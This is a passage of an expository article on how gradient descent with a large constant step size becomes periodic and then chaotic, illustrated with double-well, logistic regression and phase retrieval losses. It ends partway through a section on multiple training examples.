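# Chaos in Gradient Descent with a Large Constant Step Size

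## What does it mean for gradient descent to be chaotic?

Gradient descent is a method for minimizing a function by repeated steps in the direction in which the function falls fastest, and nearly all neural networks learn by some version of it. In machine learning the function is the *loss* L(θ), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits its training data. The algorithm computes the *gradient* ∇L(θ), the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and subtracts a multiple of it:

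θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The multiplier η is the *step size*, often called the learning rate. If η is small, the parameters move downhill and come to rest. If η is constant and large, their motion can be chaotic. They then stay near a minimum forever without settling there, and their path never repeats and can't be predicted far ahead, even though the rule contains no randomness.

Classical optimization theory avoids chaos by keeping steps small. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) note in *From Stability to Chaos* that if the curvature of the loss never exceeds some bound K, a step size below 1/K guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. They also note that deep learning practitioners have moved toward larger steps, because experiments have linked them to better performance on new data.

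### The update as a map

For a fixed loss L and step size η, each gradient descent update applies the function F(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), called the *gradient descent map*. Training applies F repeatedly, which produces a sequence θ, F(θ), F(F(θ)), and so on, called an *orbit* or trajectory. Dynamical systems theory studies such sequences.

The behavior described below depends on steps of finite length, which can overshoot. As the step size η tends to zero, the trajectory approaches a smooth curve, the gradient flow, along which the loss can only fall. A path that always descends cannot return to an earlier point, so it cannot cycle or wander indefinitely over the same ground.

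### The stability threshold

Whether a step is too large depends on the curvature of the loss. With one parameter, the curvature is the second derivative. With more than one, the second derivatives form a matrix called the *Hessian*, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the *sharpness*.

Take the simplest loss that has a minimum, L(x) = λx²/2, whose curvature is the same positive number λ everywhere. Its gradient is λx, so one update gives

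xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

The minimum lies at zero, which makes x itself the error, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, since η and λ are positive, and it is above −1 exactly when λ < 2/η. The value 2/η is the *stability threshold*. For λ = 1 and a start at x = 1, the possible behaviors look like this:

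| η | Factor 1 − ηλ | First iterates | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | converges from one side |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | overshoots every time, still converges |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | alternates forever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | diverges |

With many parameters, the error splits into components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each step multiplies component i by 1 − ηλᵢ. The direction of greatest curvature therefore sets the limit on the step size, which *Gradient Descent* gives as 0 < η < 2/λₘₐₓ. A smooth loss with positive curvature at its minimum is approximately quadratic nearby, so the same limit determines whether gradient descent can settle there. Pearlmutter tested this on a small network with ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian correctly predicted the edge of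 the convergent region.

### Why a quadratic is never chaotic

If two trajectories start a tiny distance apart on the same quadratic, each step also multiplies the gap between them by 1 − ηλ, wherever they are. Below the threshold η = 2/λ, the gap and the errors both shrink to zero. Above it, both grow without limit, and exactly at the threshold the gap keeps its size. In many dimensions, the same holds for each component.

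Chaos requires nearby trajectories to separate while all of them stay within a bounded region. This is impossible on a quadratic, because the gradient descent map must stretch distances in some places and compensate in others, which requires the curvature to vary.

Pearlmutter came to the same point from an experiment. Beyond the convergent region the small network did not simply diverge, as a quadratic would; in part of that region the error fluctuated in an apparently chaotic way. The hidden units of such a network saturate, so its error cannot exceed a certain height. To imitate this with one parameter, Pearlmutter chose the tulip-shaped curve L(w) = 1 − 1/(1 + w²), a valley with curvature 2 at the bottom and a nearly level plateau on either side. The gradient descent map is

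F(w) = w − 2ηw/(1 + w²)²

The minimum becomes unstable when the step size η exceeds 1, because each step then multiplies a small error by 1 − 2η, which is below −1. Nearby trajectories move away from the minimum, but they must come back rather than escape to infinity. Every step points toward the minimum, and the slope never exceeds about 0.65 in magnitude, so a step covers at most about 0.65η.

Such a map stretches a region of parameter space and folds it back over itself. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) trace chaos to this folding in the problem of writing a number as a product of two parameters. There, one update stretches and folds a particular region so that it covers itself three times.

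### The vocabulary of orbits

A *fixed point* is a point that the map leaves in place. The fixed points of gradient descent are the points where the gradient is zero, such as w = 0 on the tulip curve.

A *period-two orbit* is a pair of points between which the iterates alternate. On the tulip curve, one appears at w = ±√(√η − 1) as η passes 1. With η = 1.5, the iterates eventually alternate between about 0.474 and −0.474. The loss is then about 0.18 at every step, so someone who watched only the loss might think the algorithm had converged.

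The set where a trajectory ends up is an *attractor*, here the pair of points, and the motion before that is the *transient*. From w = 3, far out on the plateau, the first step moves w by only 0.09, so this transient is long. A transient can be irregular, so a run that looks chaotic for a thousand steps may still settle afterward.

The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting points whose trajectories end up on it. Between η = 16/9 and about 2.07, the tulip curve has two mirror-image attracting period-two orbits, and the starting point determines which one the trajectory joins. At larger step sizes, the period doubles repeatedly and the motion becomes chaotic.

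### Measuring and defining chaos

The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which neighboring trajectories separate. With one parameter, a small gap at xₜ changes in one step by the factor F′(xₜ) = 1 − ηL″(xₜ). Over many steps the factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the exponent is the long-run average

χ = lim (1/n) Σ log |1 − ηL″(xₜ)| as n → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first n steps. On the period-two orbit at η = 1.5 each step shrinks a small gap to about 0.47 of its size, so χ ≈ −0.76 and neighbors fall into line.

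According to *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), gradient descent on a double-well loss amounts to repeatedly tripling an angle on a circle when the step size is the largest that keeps trajectories bounded. Each step also triples the gap between two nearby angles, so the exponent is positive, with χ = log 3 ≈ 1.1. A rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place takes about 34 steps to grow as large as the angle itself.

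With many parameters, the factor becomes the matrix I − ηH(θₜ), where H is the Hessian and I the identity, and the exponent is the growth rate of the product of these matrices. *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* (Park and Yun, 2025) proposes a quantity that is easier to track during training, the running average of log ‖I − ηH(θₜ)‖. A positive average is weak evidence of chaos, for two reasons. The direction that stretches most can change from one step to the next, so the average can overstate how fast nearby trajectories separate. Also, a single direction with zero curvature keeps every term of the average at or above zero.

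Liang and Montúfar remark that chaos has no universal definition, and theorems about gradient descent use several. *Li–Yorke chaos*, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, applies to a map of an interval into itself. The map must have orbits of every period and an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then move apart. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of this kind has both properties if it has even one orbit of period three. Angle tripling has such an orbit, which goes from roughly 13.8 degrees to 41.5, then to 124.6, and back to 13.8.

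A map can be Li–Yorke chaotic even if its irregular trajectories are so rare that a random starting point never produces one. Chen and colleagues study a family of cubic maps that describes gradient descent in certain regression problems. They prove that if such a map has a stable periodic orbit, almost every trajectory settles into a repeating cycle, even at step sizes where the map is Li–Yorke chaotic. In a training run, a positive Lyapunov exponent from a typical starting point is therefore a better sign of irregular behavior.

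*Topological entropy* measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. Call two trajectories of length N distinct at precision ε if they are more than ε apart at some step, and let r(N, ε) be the largest number of pairwise distinct trajectories. The entropy is the rate at which log r(N, ε) grows per step as N increases, in the limit as ε goes to zero. Under angle tripling, r(N, ε) triples with each step, so the entropy is log 3. Positive entropy is a common hallmark of chaos, but it too can come from a negligible set of starting points.

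The mathematician Robert Devaney's stricter definition requires sensitivity to the starting point everywhere, periodic points arbitrarily close to every point, and trajectories that lead from any region to any other. A system can meet one definition of chaos but not another. Liang and Montúfar prove that gradient descent on their factorization problem has entropy of at least log 3, yet it does not meet Devaney's definition when the factors are vectors with two or more entries.

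### Distributions in place of points

Even when single trajectories are unpredictable, their statistics may be simple. An *invariant distribution* is a probability distribution over parameters that one update leaves unchanged. For example, if angles are spread evenly around a circle, tripling each angle leaves them spread evenly.

An invariant distribution is *ergodic* if almost every trajectory that starts from it spends, in the long run, a fraction of its steps in each region equal to that region's probability. Averages over time then equal averages over the distribution. For example, under angle tripling, almost every trajectory spends a quarter of its steps in any given quarter of the circle.

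*Mixing* is stronger than ergodicity. It means that a cluster of starting points spreads out until its proportions match the invariant distribution. Under angle tripling, for example, an arc one degree wide covers the whole circle after six steps. The distribution that puts half its weight on each point of a period-two orbit is ergodic but not mixing, because a cluster that starts at one point alternates between the two and never spreads.

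### Divergence, regular oscillation and random noise

Nearby trajectories separate when gradient descent diverges, just as they do when it is chaotic. On the quadratic with λ = 1 and η = 2.5, the exponent is log 1.5, which is positive, but the trajectories diverge to infinity. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, therefore treat a positive exponent as necessary but not sufficient for chaos. Chen and colleagues define the chaotic phase as one in which trajectories also stay bounded for almost every starting point.

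The loss can oscillate without gradient descent being chaotic. The iterates may be alternating regularly around a minimum, in which case a small disturbance fades. Much of the oscillation in neural networks is fairly orderly, including at the *edge of stability*, a regime in which the sharpness stays near 2/η while the loss still falls over many steps. A long periodic orbit can look irregular on a plot, so the Lyapunov exponent is a better test for chaos than visual inspection.

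Random sampling is another source of jitter. *Stochastic gradient descent* estimates the gradient from a random batch of training examples at each step, so two runs from identical parameters differ when their batches differ. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step, so in exact arithmetic two runs differ only if their starting parameters differ. Noise alone does not necessarily make runs separate. If random disturbances are added to the gradient of a quadratic below the stability threshold, the parameters jitter forever, but two copies that receive the same disturbances move closer together because the noise cancels out of their difference. Training can contain both noise and chaos, so chaos is easier to isolate in full-batch experiments.

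### Early observations

*Chaos-based Learning* (Verschure, 1991) reported chaos in a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output that was learning exclusive-or. The network updated its weights after each of the four training patterns, always in the same order, so training was deterministic but not full-batch. With the same initial weights each time, the error settled for step sizes from 1.0 to 1.25 and became chaotic above that. At η ≈ 1.77, the Lyapunov exponent of the error series was about 0.306. The positive exponent distinguished chaos from mere fluctuation, although it was measured in only one tiny network.

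Two decades later, van den Doel and Ascher (2012) made a similar observation in numerical analysis. *The chaotic nature of faster gradient descent methods* examines variants of steepest descent, a method that chooses a new step size at every iteration. On a quadratic with Hessian A and current gradient g, steepest descent uses the step size gᵀg/gᵀAg, which minimizes the loss along the gradient direction. This greedy choice is slow. *On fast integration to steady state and earlier times* (Ascher, van den Doel and colleagues, 2008) found it no faster than the best constant step size, while more aggressive choices did much better. *Faster gradient descent and the efficient recovery of images* describes some of the faster variants, which reuse the step size of an earlier iteration or compute a new one only every second step. Others multiply each step by a fixed relaxation factor.

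Van den Doel and Ascher found that several such variants have positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which are averages over a limited number of steps instead of the infinite limit. A constant step on a quadratic is never chaotic, but these step sizes depend on the current gradient, so the update is nonlinear even where the curvature is constant. The steps can also be far longer than a safe constant step. *On a Family of Relaxed Gradient Descent Methods for Quadratic Minimization* (MacDonald, Murray and Tappenden, 2024) notes that the unrelaxed step lies between 1/λₘₐₓ and 1/λₘᵢₙ. Without relaxation, steepest descent eventually zigzags in a regular pattern between two directions. A relaxation factor breaks the zigzag, and MacDonald and colleagues credit van den Doel and Ascher with showing that a fixed factor can be enough to cause chaos. MacDonald and colleagues also prove that the method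 still converges to the minimum for every fixed factor between 0 and 2, so in that case the irregularity must be in the changing direction of the gradient and the sequence of step sizes.

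## How does gradient descent near a minimum turn chaotic as the step size grows?

A constant step size cannot produce chaos on a quadratic, but it can on a loss that is only slightly more complicated. The standard example is the double well

L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4,

which has minima at x = 1 and x = −1 and a hill of height 1/4 between them. Thomas Hofmann works through it in *The Map Behind the Flow*, and most of the thresholds below come from that analysis. The slope of the loss is x(x² − 1), so the gradient descent map is

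F(x) = x − ηx(x² − 1)

The curvature is 3x² − 1. It equals 2 at both minima, is negative between about −0.577 and 0.577, and grows without limit farther out. The behavior changes at these step sizes:

| Step size η | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828 | above this value the loss can rise on the way to a minimum |
| 1 | the minima lose stability and a stable period-two orbit appears around each |
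| √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236 | the period-two orbits give way to orbits of period four |
| about 1.3023 | the period-doubling cascade ends and chaos becomes possible |
| √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598 | trajectories begin to cross from one well to the other |
| 2 | the last step size at which trajectories stay bounded |

Mathematicians knew this sequence long before anyone connected it with machine learning. The ecologist Robert May, and later Rogers and Whitley, studied the cubic maps αz³ + (1 − α)z for α between 0 and 4. After a rescaling of x, gradient descent on the double well is the map with α = η + 2 and the opposite sign, which cancels in every second iterate. John Milnor's *Remarks on iterated cubic maps* describes the parameter space of general cubic maps. In optimization, Chen and colleagues derived an equivalent map from quadratic regression, and *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial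 neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the double well as a toy model of training.

### Convergence with a rising loss

The quantity r = x² − 1 measures the distance from the minima, and the loss is r²/4. One update multiplies x by 1 − ηr, which turns r into r·q(r), where

q(r) = η²r² − η(2 − η)r + 1 − 2η

The loss falls in a step exactly when q(r) lies between −1 and 1. For starting points from which gradient descent converges, q never exceeds 1, so only the lower limit matters. The lowest value of q is −η − η²/4, which reaches −1 at η = 2√2 − 2, so the loss never rises for step sizes up to that value.

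For step sizes η between 0.828 and 1, gradient descent still converges, but an iterate can overshoot the minimum and land on the other side at a higher loss. With η = 0.9 and a start at x = 1.27, the first step moves x to 0.57 and raises the loss from 0.094 to 0.114. The second step lowers the loss to below 0.007. Such a temporary rise in loss before convergence is a small *catapult*.

The iterates diverge if the starting point is farther than √(1 + 2/η) from zero. At exactly that distance, each update sends x to −x. This boundary is at about 1.79 for η = 0.9. It moves inward as the step size grows, causing the bounded motion to break down at η = 2.

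### The period-two orbit

Above η = 1, iterates near the positive minimum settle on a period-two orbit, whose points are

x = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

At η = 1.1, the two points of the orbit are about 0.815 and 1.116. A mirror-image pair surrounds the negative minimum. Chen and Bruna (2022) proved in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* that gradient descent converges to such an orbit even from starting points not close to it.

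The stability threshold 2/η is about 1.82 here. The curvature is 0.99 at the lower point of the orbit, which is below the threshold, and 2.74 at the upper point, which is above it. This must happen at every η above 1. The orbit's two steps have equal length and opposite direction, so the slope must change by 2/η times the distance between the points. The average curvature along the segment between them is therefore exactly 2/η, a result that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) derives for any smooth loss. Since the curvature of the double well increases with x on the positive side, it must be below 2/η at the lower point and above it at the upper one.

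The orbit is stable because a step from its flatter point shrinks a small gap between two trajectories by a larger factor than a step from its sharper point widens it. At η = 1.1, a step from the sharper, upper point roughly doubles the gap, and a step from the flatter, lower point shrinks it to about 9 percent, so two steps leave about 18 percent of the original gap. The loss alternates between about 0.015 at the sharper point and 0.028 at the flatter one, so it rises when the curvature falls.

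The distance between the two points is √(1 − 1/η), which is zero at the threshold and grows quickly above it. When the step size is only 1 percent above the threshold, the points are already about 0.1 apart. Litman shows that this square-root growth is typical of orbits that appear at the threshold, and measures it in a small two-layer linear network.

### A test for a gentle loss of stability

In the double well, a step size slightly above the threshold causes only a small oscillation. On other losses, it makes the iterates diverge. In one dimension, three derivatives at the minimum usually determine which happens.

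Put the minimum at zero and write f″, f‴ and f⁗ for the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss there. At the threshold η = 2/f″, the gradient descent map is approximately

F(x) ≈ −x − (f‴/f″)x² − (f⁗/3f″)x³

Apply it twice. The first step flips x to the other side of the minimum and the second flips it back, so the quadratic terms cancel. What remains is

F(F(x)) ≈ x − (2/3) · (3f‴² − f″f⁗)/f″² · x³

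If 3f‴² is greater than f″f⁗, two steps bring a nearby iterate slightly closer to the minimum. When η increases a little, the minimum repels nearby points, but the cubic term still pulls them back. The period-two orbit lies at the small distance where these two effects balance.

For the double well, the derivatives are 2, 6 and 6, so the test compares 108 with 12 and the minimum passes easily. At exactly η = 1, iterates still converge, but very slowly. The error after t steps is roughly 1/(4√t), which is about 0.0025 after 10,000 steps.

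Chen and Bruna proved that a period-two orbit exists under this condition when f‴ is not zero. They treated minima with f‴ = 0 separately. One example is the minimum of sin x at −π/2, where the fourth derivative is negative and the orbit also exists. They also applied the test to losses of the form (g(x) − y)², the squared error of a one-parameter model g. At a perfect fit where g′ is not zero, g′g‴ < 6g″² is sufficient for the orbit to exist. They list models built from the sigmoid, tanh, exponential and logarithm functions among those that meet this condition.

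Bifurcation theory, which studies how the long-run behavior of a system changes with a parameter, has a name for this transition. It is a *flip bifurcation*, and its type depends on a number known as the first Lyapunov coefficient, which is a different thing from the Lyapunov exponent. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, points out that 3f‴² − f″f⁗ is this coefficient up to a positive factor. A positive value means that the new orbit is stable. With many parameters and an isolated minimum whose sharpest direction v is unique, the coefficient becomes

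c₁ = (η/2)∇³L[v, v, h] − (η/6)∇⁴L[v, v, v, v], with h = H⁻¹∇³L[v, v],

where H is the Hessian at the minimum and ∇³L and ∇⁴L are the arrays of third and fourth derivatives. Gan credits Mulayoff and Stich with the proof that a positive c₁ gives stable oscillation just above the threshold.

The loss x²/2 + x⁴/4, whose curvature increases on both sides of the minimum, fails the test. Its second, third and fourth derivatives at zero are 1, 0 and 6, so the test compares 0 with 6. An unstable period-two orbit already exists below the threshold η = 2, at x = ±√(2/η − 1). Iterates that start between its two points converge to the minimum, and those that start outside diverge. At η = 1.9 the two points are only about 0.23 from the minimum. They move into the minimum as η approaches 2, and above 2 even an iterate that starts very close to the minimum diverges.

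Litman's analysis gives the same rule for small orbits in general. They appear above the threshold if the test succeeds and below it if the test fails. The iterates don't necessarily diverge when the test fails, because the test describes only the neighborhood of the minimum. If the loss flattens farther out, the iterates may jump to a large oscillation there.

### The period-doubling cascade

Over one full cycle of the period-two orbit in the double well, a small displacement changes by the factor

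9 − 2(1 + η)²

This *multiplier* is 1 when the orbit appears. It falls to zero at η = 3/√2 − 1, about 1.121, where disturbances fade fastest, and reaches −1 at η = √5 − 1. Above that step size, a displaced iterate lands on the opposite side of the orbit point every two steps, slightly farther away each time.

The minimum lost its stability in the same way at η = 1. Seen every second step, each point of the orbit is a fixed point whose multiplier has passed −1, and it too splits into a pair. The result is a stable orbit of period four. The same thing then happens to that orbit, and so on:

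| Transition | Step size η | Gap since the previous transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1.23607 | 0.23607 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.28803 | 0.05196 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.29923 | 0.01120 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.30163 | 0.00240 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.30214 | 0.00051 |

The later gaps between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, the *Feigenbaum constant*, which appears in the period-doubling cascades of many one-dimensional maps. Because the gaps shrink geometrically, infinitely many doublings occur before the step size reaches about 1.3023.

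Only the first few period doublings are likely to be visible in practice. *The Map Behind the Flow* cites a classical result that each further doubling in a noisy cascade tolerates about 6.6 times less noise than the one before.

### Chaotic bands and stable windows

Above 1.3023, the iterates can move irregularly within a band around each minimum. The shape of the map explains why. For positive x, F rises until

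x = √((1 + η)/(3η))

and then falls. Two trajectories on opposite sides of this *critical point* can land in the same place, so the map folds the line over at that point. Elsewhere in the band it often stretches distances.

The fold also sets the limits of the band. At η = 1.5 the critical point is about 0.745. It maps to 1.242, the highest value that iterates near the positive minimum can reach, which in turn maps to 0.230, the lowest. The next iterates are about 0.557, 1.133, 0.651, 1.213 and 0.354. A trajectory that starts near x = 1 stays between 0.23 and 1.24, so it can go at most 0.24 to the right of the minimum but three quarters of the way to the hilltop on the left.

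*Periodic windows* interrupt the chaos at larger step sizes. These are intervals of η in which a stable cycle returns. Near η = 1.453, for example, the iterates settle on an orbit of period three that visits about 0.75, 1.23 and 0.33. The first point lies almost exactly at the critical point, where the map's slope is zero. Small gaps between trajectories nearly vanish there, which outweighs the stretching at the other two points.

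This window opens at about η = 1.45. Below that value, the graph of three successive updates, F(F(F(x))), passes close to the line y = x near the critical point without touching it. The graph touches the line when the window opens and crosses it twice just above that value, creating one stable and one unstable orbit of period three. *Stability and chaos in real polynomial maps* (2017) discusses this *tangent bifurcation*, one of the two most common kinds of bifurcation in real one-dimensional maps. The other kind, period doubling, ends the stable period-three orbit at about η = 1.46, and orbits of period 6, 12 and so on follow.

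For the equivalent map rx − x³, where r = 1 + η, *Cycles of the logistic map* (2012) gives polynomials that determine the values of r at which short cycles appear and at which their periods double.

In the period-three window, the map is Li–Yorke chaotic, but almost every trajectory that starts near the minimum becomes periodic. A typical trajectory therefore has a negative Lyapunov exponent inside a window, even when the exponent is positive at step sizes on either side.

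A stable cycle could in principle be hard to find, since it might attract only a tiny set of starting points. The double well rules this out. Its map has a negative *Schwarzian derivative*,

F‴/F′ − (3/2)(F″/F′)²,

wherever F′ is not zero. By a theorem of Singer, every stable cycle of this map must then attract at least one critical point. There are only two, at ±√((1 + η)/(3η)), so there are at most two stable cycles at any step size, and iterating from these two points will reveal them. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Strange bifurcation diagrams*, use the same method to map the windows of another family. They also count as a window any range of parameters with a stable cycle of small intervals. Iterates visit such intervals in a fixed order but can move irregularly within them.

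### Crossing between wells and escape

At η = 1.5, a trajectory that starts near one minimum never reaches the other, because even its highest possible value, 1.242, maps to a positive number. As η grows, the highest value rises and maps to a smaller number. At η = √27/2 − 1, about 1.598, the highest value is 1.275 and maps to exactly zero, the top of the hill between the minima.

Beyond this step size, an iterate that lands close enough to the critical point overshoots so far that the next step carries it over the hill, and the two bands join. Just above the threshold, only a narrow range of positions leads to a crossing, so a trajectory can stay in one well for a long time before it switches.

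At η = 2 the map becomes F(x) = 3x − 2x³. If x = √2 sin φ, the next iterate is √2 sin 3φ. This is the angle-tripling map from the previous section, whose Lyapunov exponent is log 3. The iterates range over the whole interval from −√2 to √2. The average loss along a typical trajectory is 1/8, half the height of the hill, so gradient descent makes no progress in the long run.

Bounded motion ends at η = 2 because the escape boundary, √(1 + 2/η), has moved inward to √2 and the largest overshoot has grown to the same value. For any larger η, an iterate near the critical point can land outside the boundary, after which it diverges. Trajectories may move irregularly for a while first, but almost all of them eventually escape.

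### Is nonconvexity needed?

A loss is *convex* if its curvature is nowhere negative, so a convex loss cannot have two valleys with a hill between them. The double well is not convex, but its period-doubling cascade does not depend on this. At η = 1.3023, where the cascade ends, the iterates around the positive minimum stay between about 0.5825 and 1.178, and the curvature is positive throughout that range. Replacing the loss to the left of 0.577 with a straight line would make it convex without changing any orbit in the cascade around that minimum.

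Common convex losses show the same behavior. *Logistic regression* is a classification method that estimates the probability that an example with features x belongs to the positive class as σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its loss is always convex. If some w classifies all the training examples correctly, the data are *separable*, and the loss keeps falling as w grows in the right direction. Gradient descent then finds a good classifier with any constant step size. If no such w exists and the features span the whole space, the minimum lies at a finite point, which a large step can overshoot.

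The simplest nonseparable case has one parameter and one feature value, x = 1, with a fraction b of the examples labeled positive and the rest negative. The slope of the loss is σ(w) − b, and the curvature at the minimum is b(1 − b). For every b, the minimum loses stability gently as the step size grows.

When the labels are evenly split, the period-two orbit appears at η = 8 and remains stable at every larger step size, so typical trajectories never become chaotic. An uneven split breaks this symmetry and allows much more complicated motion. After rescaling, gradient descent on this problem is the map that Bielawski and colleagues study, with their parameter a as the step size. Their diagram at η = 100 is largely irregular, interrupted by periodic windows.

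A large period-three window surrounds b = 1/3. Far from w = 0, σ(w) is almost exactly 0 or 1, so each update moves w up by about 33.3 on the negative side and down by about 66.7 on the positive side. Two steps up and one step down nearly cancel, which produces the three-step cycle. Because three updates return almost every point in that region close to where it started, a tiny change in b can move the stable cycle a long way. Near b = 0.1064, Bielawski and colleagues found both a stable periodic orbit and a stable cycle of intervals, and which one the trajectory joins depends on where it starts.

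In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) ran 500,000 updates from each of 1,024 random starting points at every step size on two real datasets. The iterates converged at step sizes up to 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum. Above that value, they entered cycles whose period doubled as the step size grew, and then became chaotic. On a small synthetic dataset with 12 examples and a step size of 35, a start far from zero led to a cycle of period two, and a start near zero led to a cycle of period eight.

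Meng and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a convex loss can fail to converge even with a step size below 2/λ. With one parameter, it converges from every starting point if η is at most 1/λ. On the flatter side of the minimum, the curvature is below λ, so steps of this size cannot overshoot. But for every step size above 1/λ and up to 2/λ, they constructed a dataset on which gradient descent has a stable cycle. The minimum is also stable below 2/λ, so iterates that start close enough to it still converge.

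One of their datasets starts with 250 points at x = 1 and 200 at x = −1, all labeled positive. With η = 1.5/λ, gradient descent converges from the chosen starting point. They then added 15 points at x = 70, also labeled positive. When w is clearly positive, the model classifies these outliers correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute almost nothing to the slope. When w is negative, each contributes a large, nearly constant slope. From the same starting point, with η again set to 1.5/λ and λ recomputed for the new data, the iterates now move down the flatter side for several steps and overshoot zero, where the large slope sends them back to where they began, completing a cycle of period seven.

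The same construction can be adapted to give cycles of other lengths, although Meng and colleagues only sketch how. A cycle of period three would imply Li–Yorke chaos below the stability threshold. One of their constructed datasets produced an apparently irregular loss at such a step size, but they did not prove that it was chaotic. With two or more parameters, even η ≤ 1/λ no longer guarantees convergence. They built a two-parameter example with a cycle of period 13 at η = 0.4/λ, using two groups of outliers that push the iterates in different directions.

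These constructions depend on extreme data. The real datasets had features scaled to between −1 and 1, and no run on them showed a clear cycle below 2/λ. Meng and colleagues therefore asked whether giving all examples the same length would rule out such cycles. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that it does with one parameter, but that cycles can still occur in higher dimensions.

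## Do learning problems show the same sequence of behaviours?

Some learning problems reduce exactly to the double-well test function. Chen and colleagues proved this for a regression model with a quadratic output and for a small neural network. Gradient descent on deep linear networks follows closely related maps, whose thresholds depend on the number of layers and the target the network must learn.

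### From regression to a cubic map

In *phase retrieval*, the task is to recover a signal w from measurements that record the size of X·w but not its sign, where X is a known vector. The model predicts (X·w)² and compares it with a measured value y. Chen and colleagues treat a slightly more general model,

g(w) = γ(X·w)²/2 + c(X·w), with loss ½(g(w) − y)²,

which becomes phase retrieval when γ = 2 and c = 0.

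Let e = g(w) − y be the error, and let α = c + γX·w. Completing the square gives

e = α²/(2γ) − β, where β = y + c²/(2γ)

The gradient of the loss is eαX, so each update moves w along the fixed direction X. It multiplies α by 1 − κe, where κ = ηγ‖X‖². Since e + β is proportional to α², the same update multiplies e + β by (1 − κe)². In terms of the rescaled error z = κe, this is

z + a → (1 − z)²(z + a), where a = κβ = η‖X‖²(γy + c²/2)

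Subtracting a from both sides leaves the cubic map

z → z + z(z − 2)(z + a)

The vector w may have thousands of components, but this single number determines how the loss evolves.

The double well leads to the same map. Each update multiplies x by 1 − η(x² − 1). If z = η(x² − 1), then z + η = ηx², so the update multiplies z + η by (1 − z)². This is the rule above with a = η, so every threshold in η from the previous section is also a threshold in a. Since z does not depend on the sign of x, the two wells become one. The minima lie at z = 0, the hilltop at z = −a and the escape boundary at z = 2.

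In the regression problem, a depends on the data as well as the step size. For phase retrieval, it equals 2ηy‖X‖². If X has length 1 and y = 4, then a = 8η, so gradient descent converges for step sizes up to 0.125 and stays bounded up to 0.25. Doubling y halves both limits. Even within these limits, the iterates diverge from any starting point with z above 2. At η = 0.1, this happens when |X·w| exceeds √14, or about 3.74.

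### The five phases

Chen and colleagues divide the range of a into five phases. The descriptions below apply to almost every start between z = −a and z = 2:

| Phase | Range of a | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| monotonic | up to 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828 | the error shrinks at every step |
| catapult | 0.828 to 1 | the error can grow for a while, then converges to zero |
| periodic | 1 to a* | the error stays bounded without converging, and the map is not Li–Yorke chaotic |
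| chaotic | a* to 2 | the error stays bounded without converging, and the map is Li–Yorke chaotic |
| divergent | above 2 | the error grows without limit |

Their formal definition of the catapult phase is stricter than the table's because it requires the error to keep growing from time to time, however long training continues. This cannot happen when a is below 1, because close to the minimum each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 2a. The magnitude of this factor is less than 1, so the error eventually shrinks at every step.

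The sharpness in this model is (3z + 2a)/η. In the catapult phase it converges to a value between about 1.66/η and 2/η, which Chen and colleagues offer as an explanation of the edge of stability. The explanation is only partial, because the data determine the final sharpness, (2γy + c²)‖X‖², regardless of the step size. It is therefore near 2/η only if someone chooses η to make it so. At the edge of stability in neural networks, by contrast, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η.

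### What the chaotic label leaves open

The theorem shows that the onset a* exists but gives no formula for it. The two wells of the double well join at a = √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598, and the proof shows Li–Yorke chaos from that value upward. At that value, four successive iterates are about −1.454, −0.732, 1 and −1.598. The sequence rises twice and then falls below its starting point, which is enough for Li and Yorke's theorem to apply.

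Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the onset of chaos a* is the value of a at which the first period-three orbit appears, about 1.450, because a single period-three orbit implies Li–Yorke chaos. They conjecture a slightly higher value, about 1.453, which is the smallest a for which the critical point (1 − 2a)/3 lies on a period-three orbit. An orbit through the critical point is stable and persists when a decreases slightly, so period-three orbits already exist just below 1.453.

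A system labelled chaotic can still settle into regular motion, because a stable cycle can attract almost every trajectory, as it does in the period-three window. The theorem does not give the values of a at which this happens.

The periodic label is no more reliable. At a value of a near 1.361, the third iterate of the critical point lands exactly on the unstable minimum. By Singer's theorem, the map then has no stable cycle, and typical trajectories are irregular. But once a trajectory enters its band, each iterate lands on the opposite side of the minimum from the one before. This alternation rules out an orbit of period three, so the map is not Li–Yorke chaotic and the theorem places it in the periodic phase.

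### Many examples and a small network

With several training examples, the reduction still works if their feature vectors are orthogonal. The error on example j moves w along Xⱼ, which leaves Xᵢ·w unchanged for every other example i. Each example then has its own cubic map, with its own value

aᵢ = (η/n)‖Xᵢ‖²(γyᵢ + cᵢ²/2)

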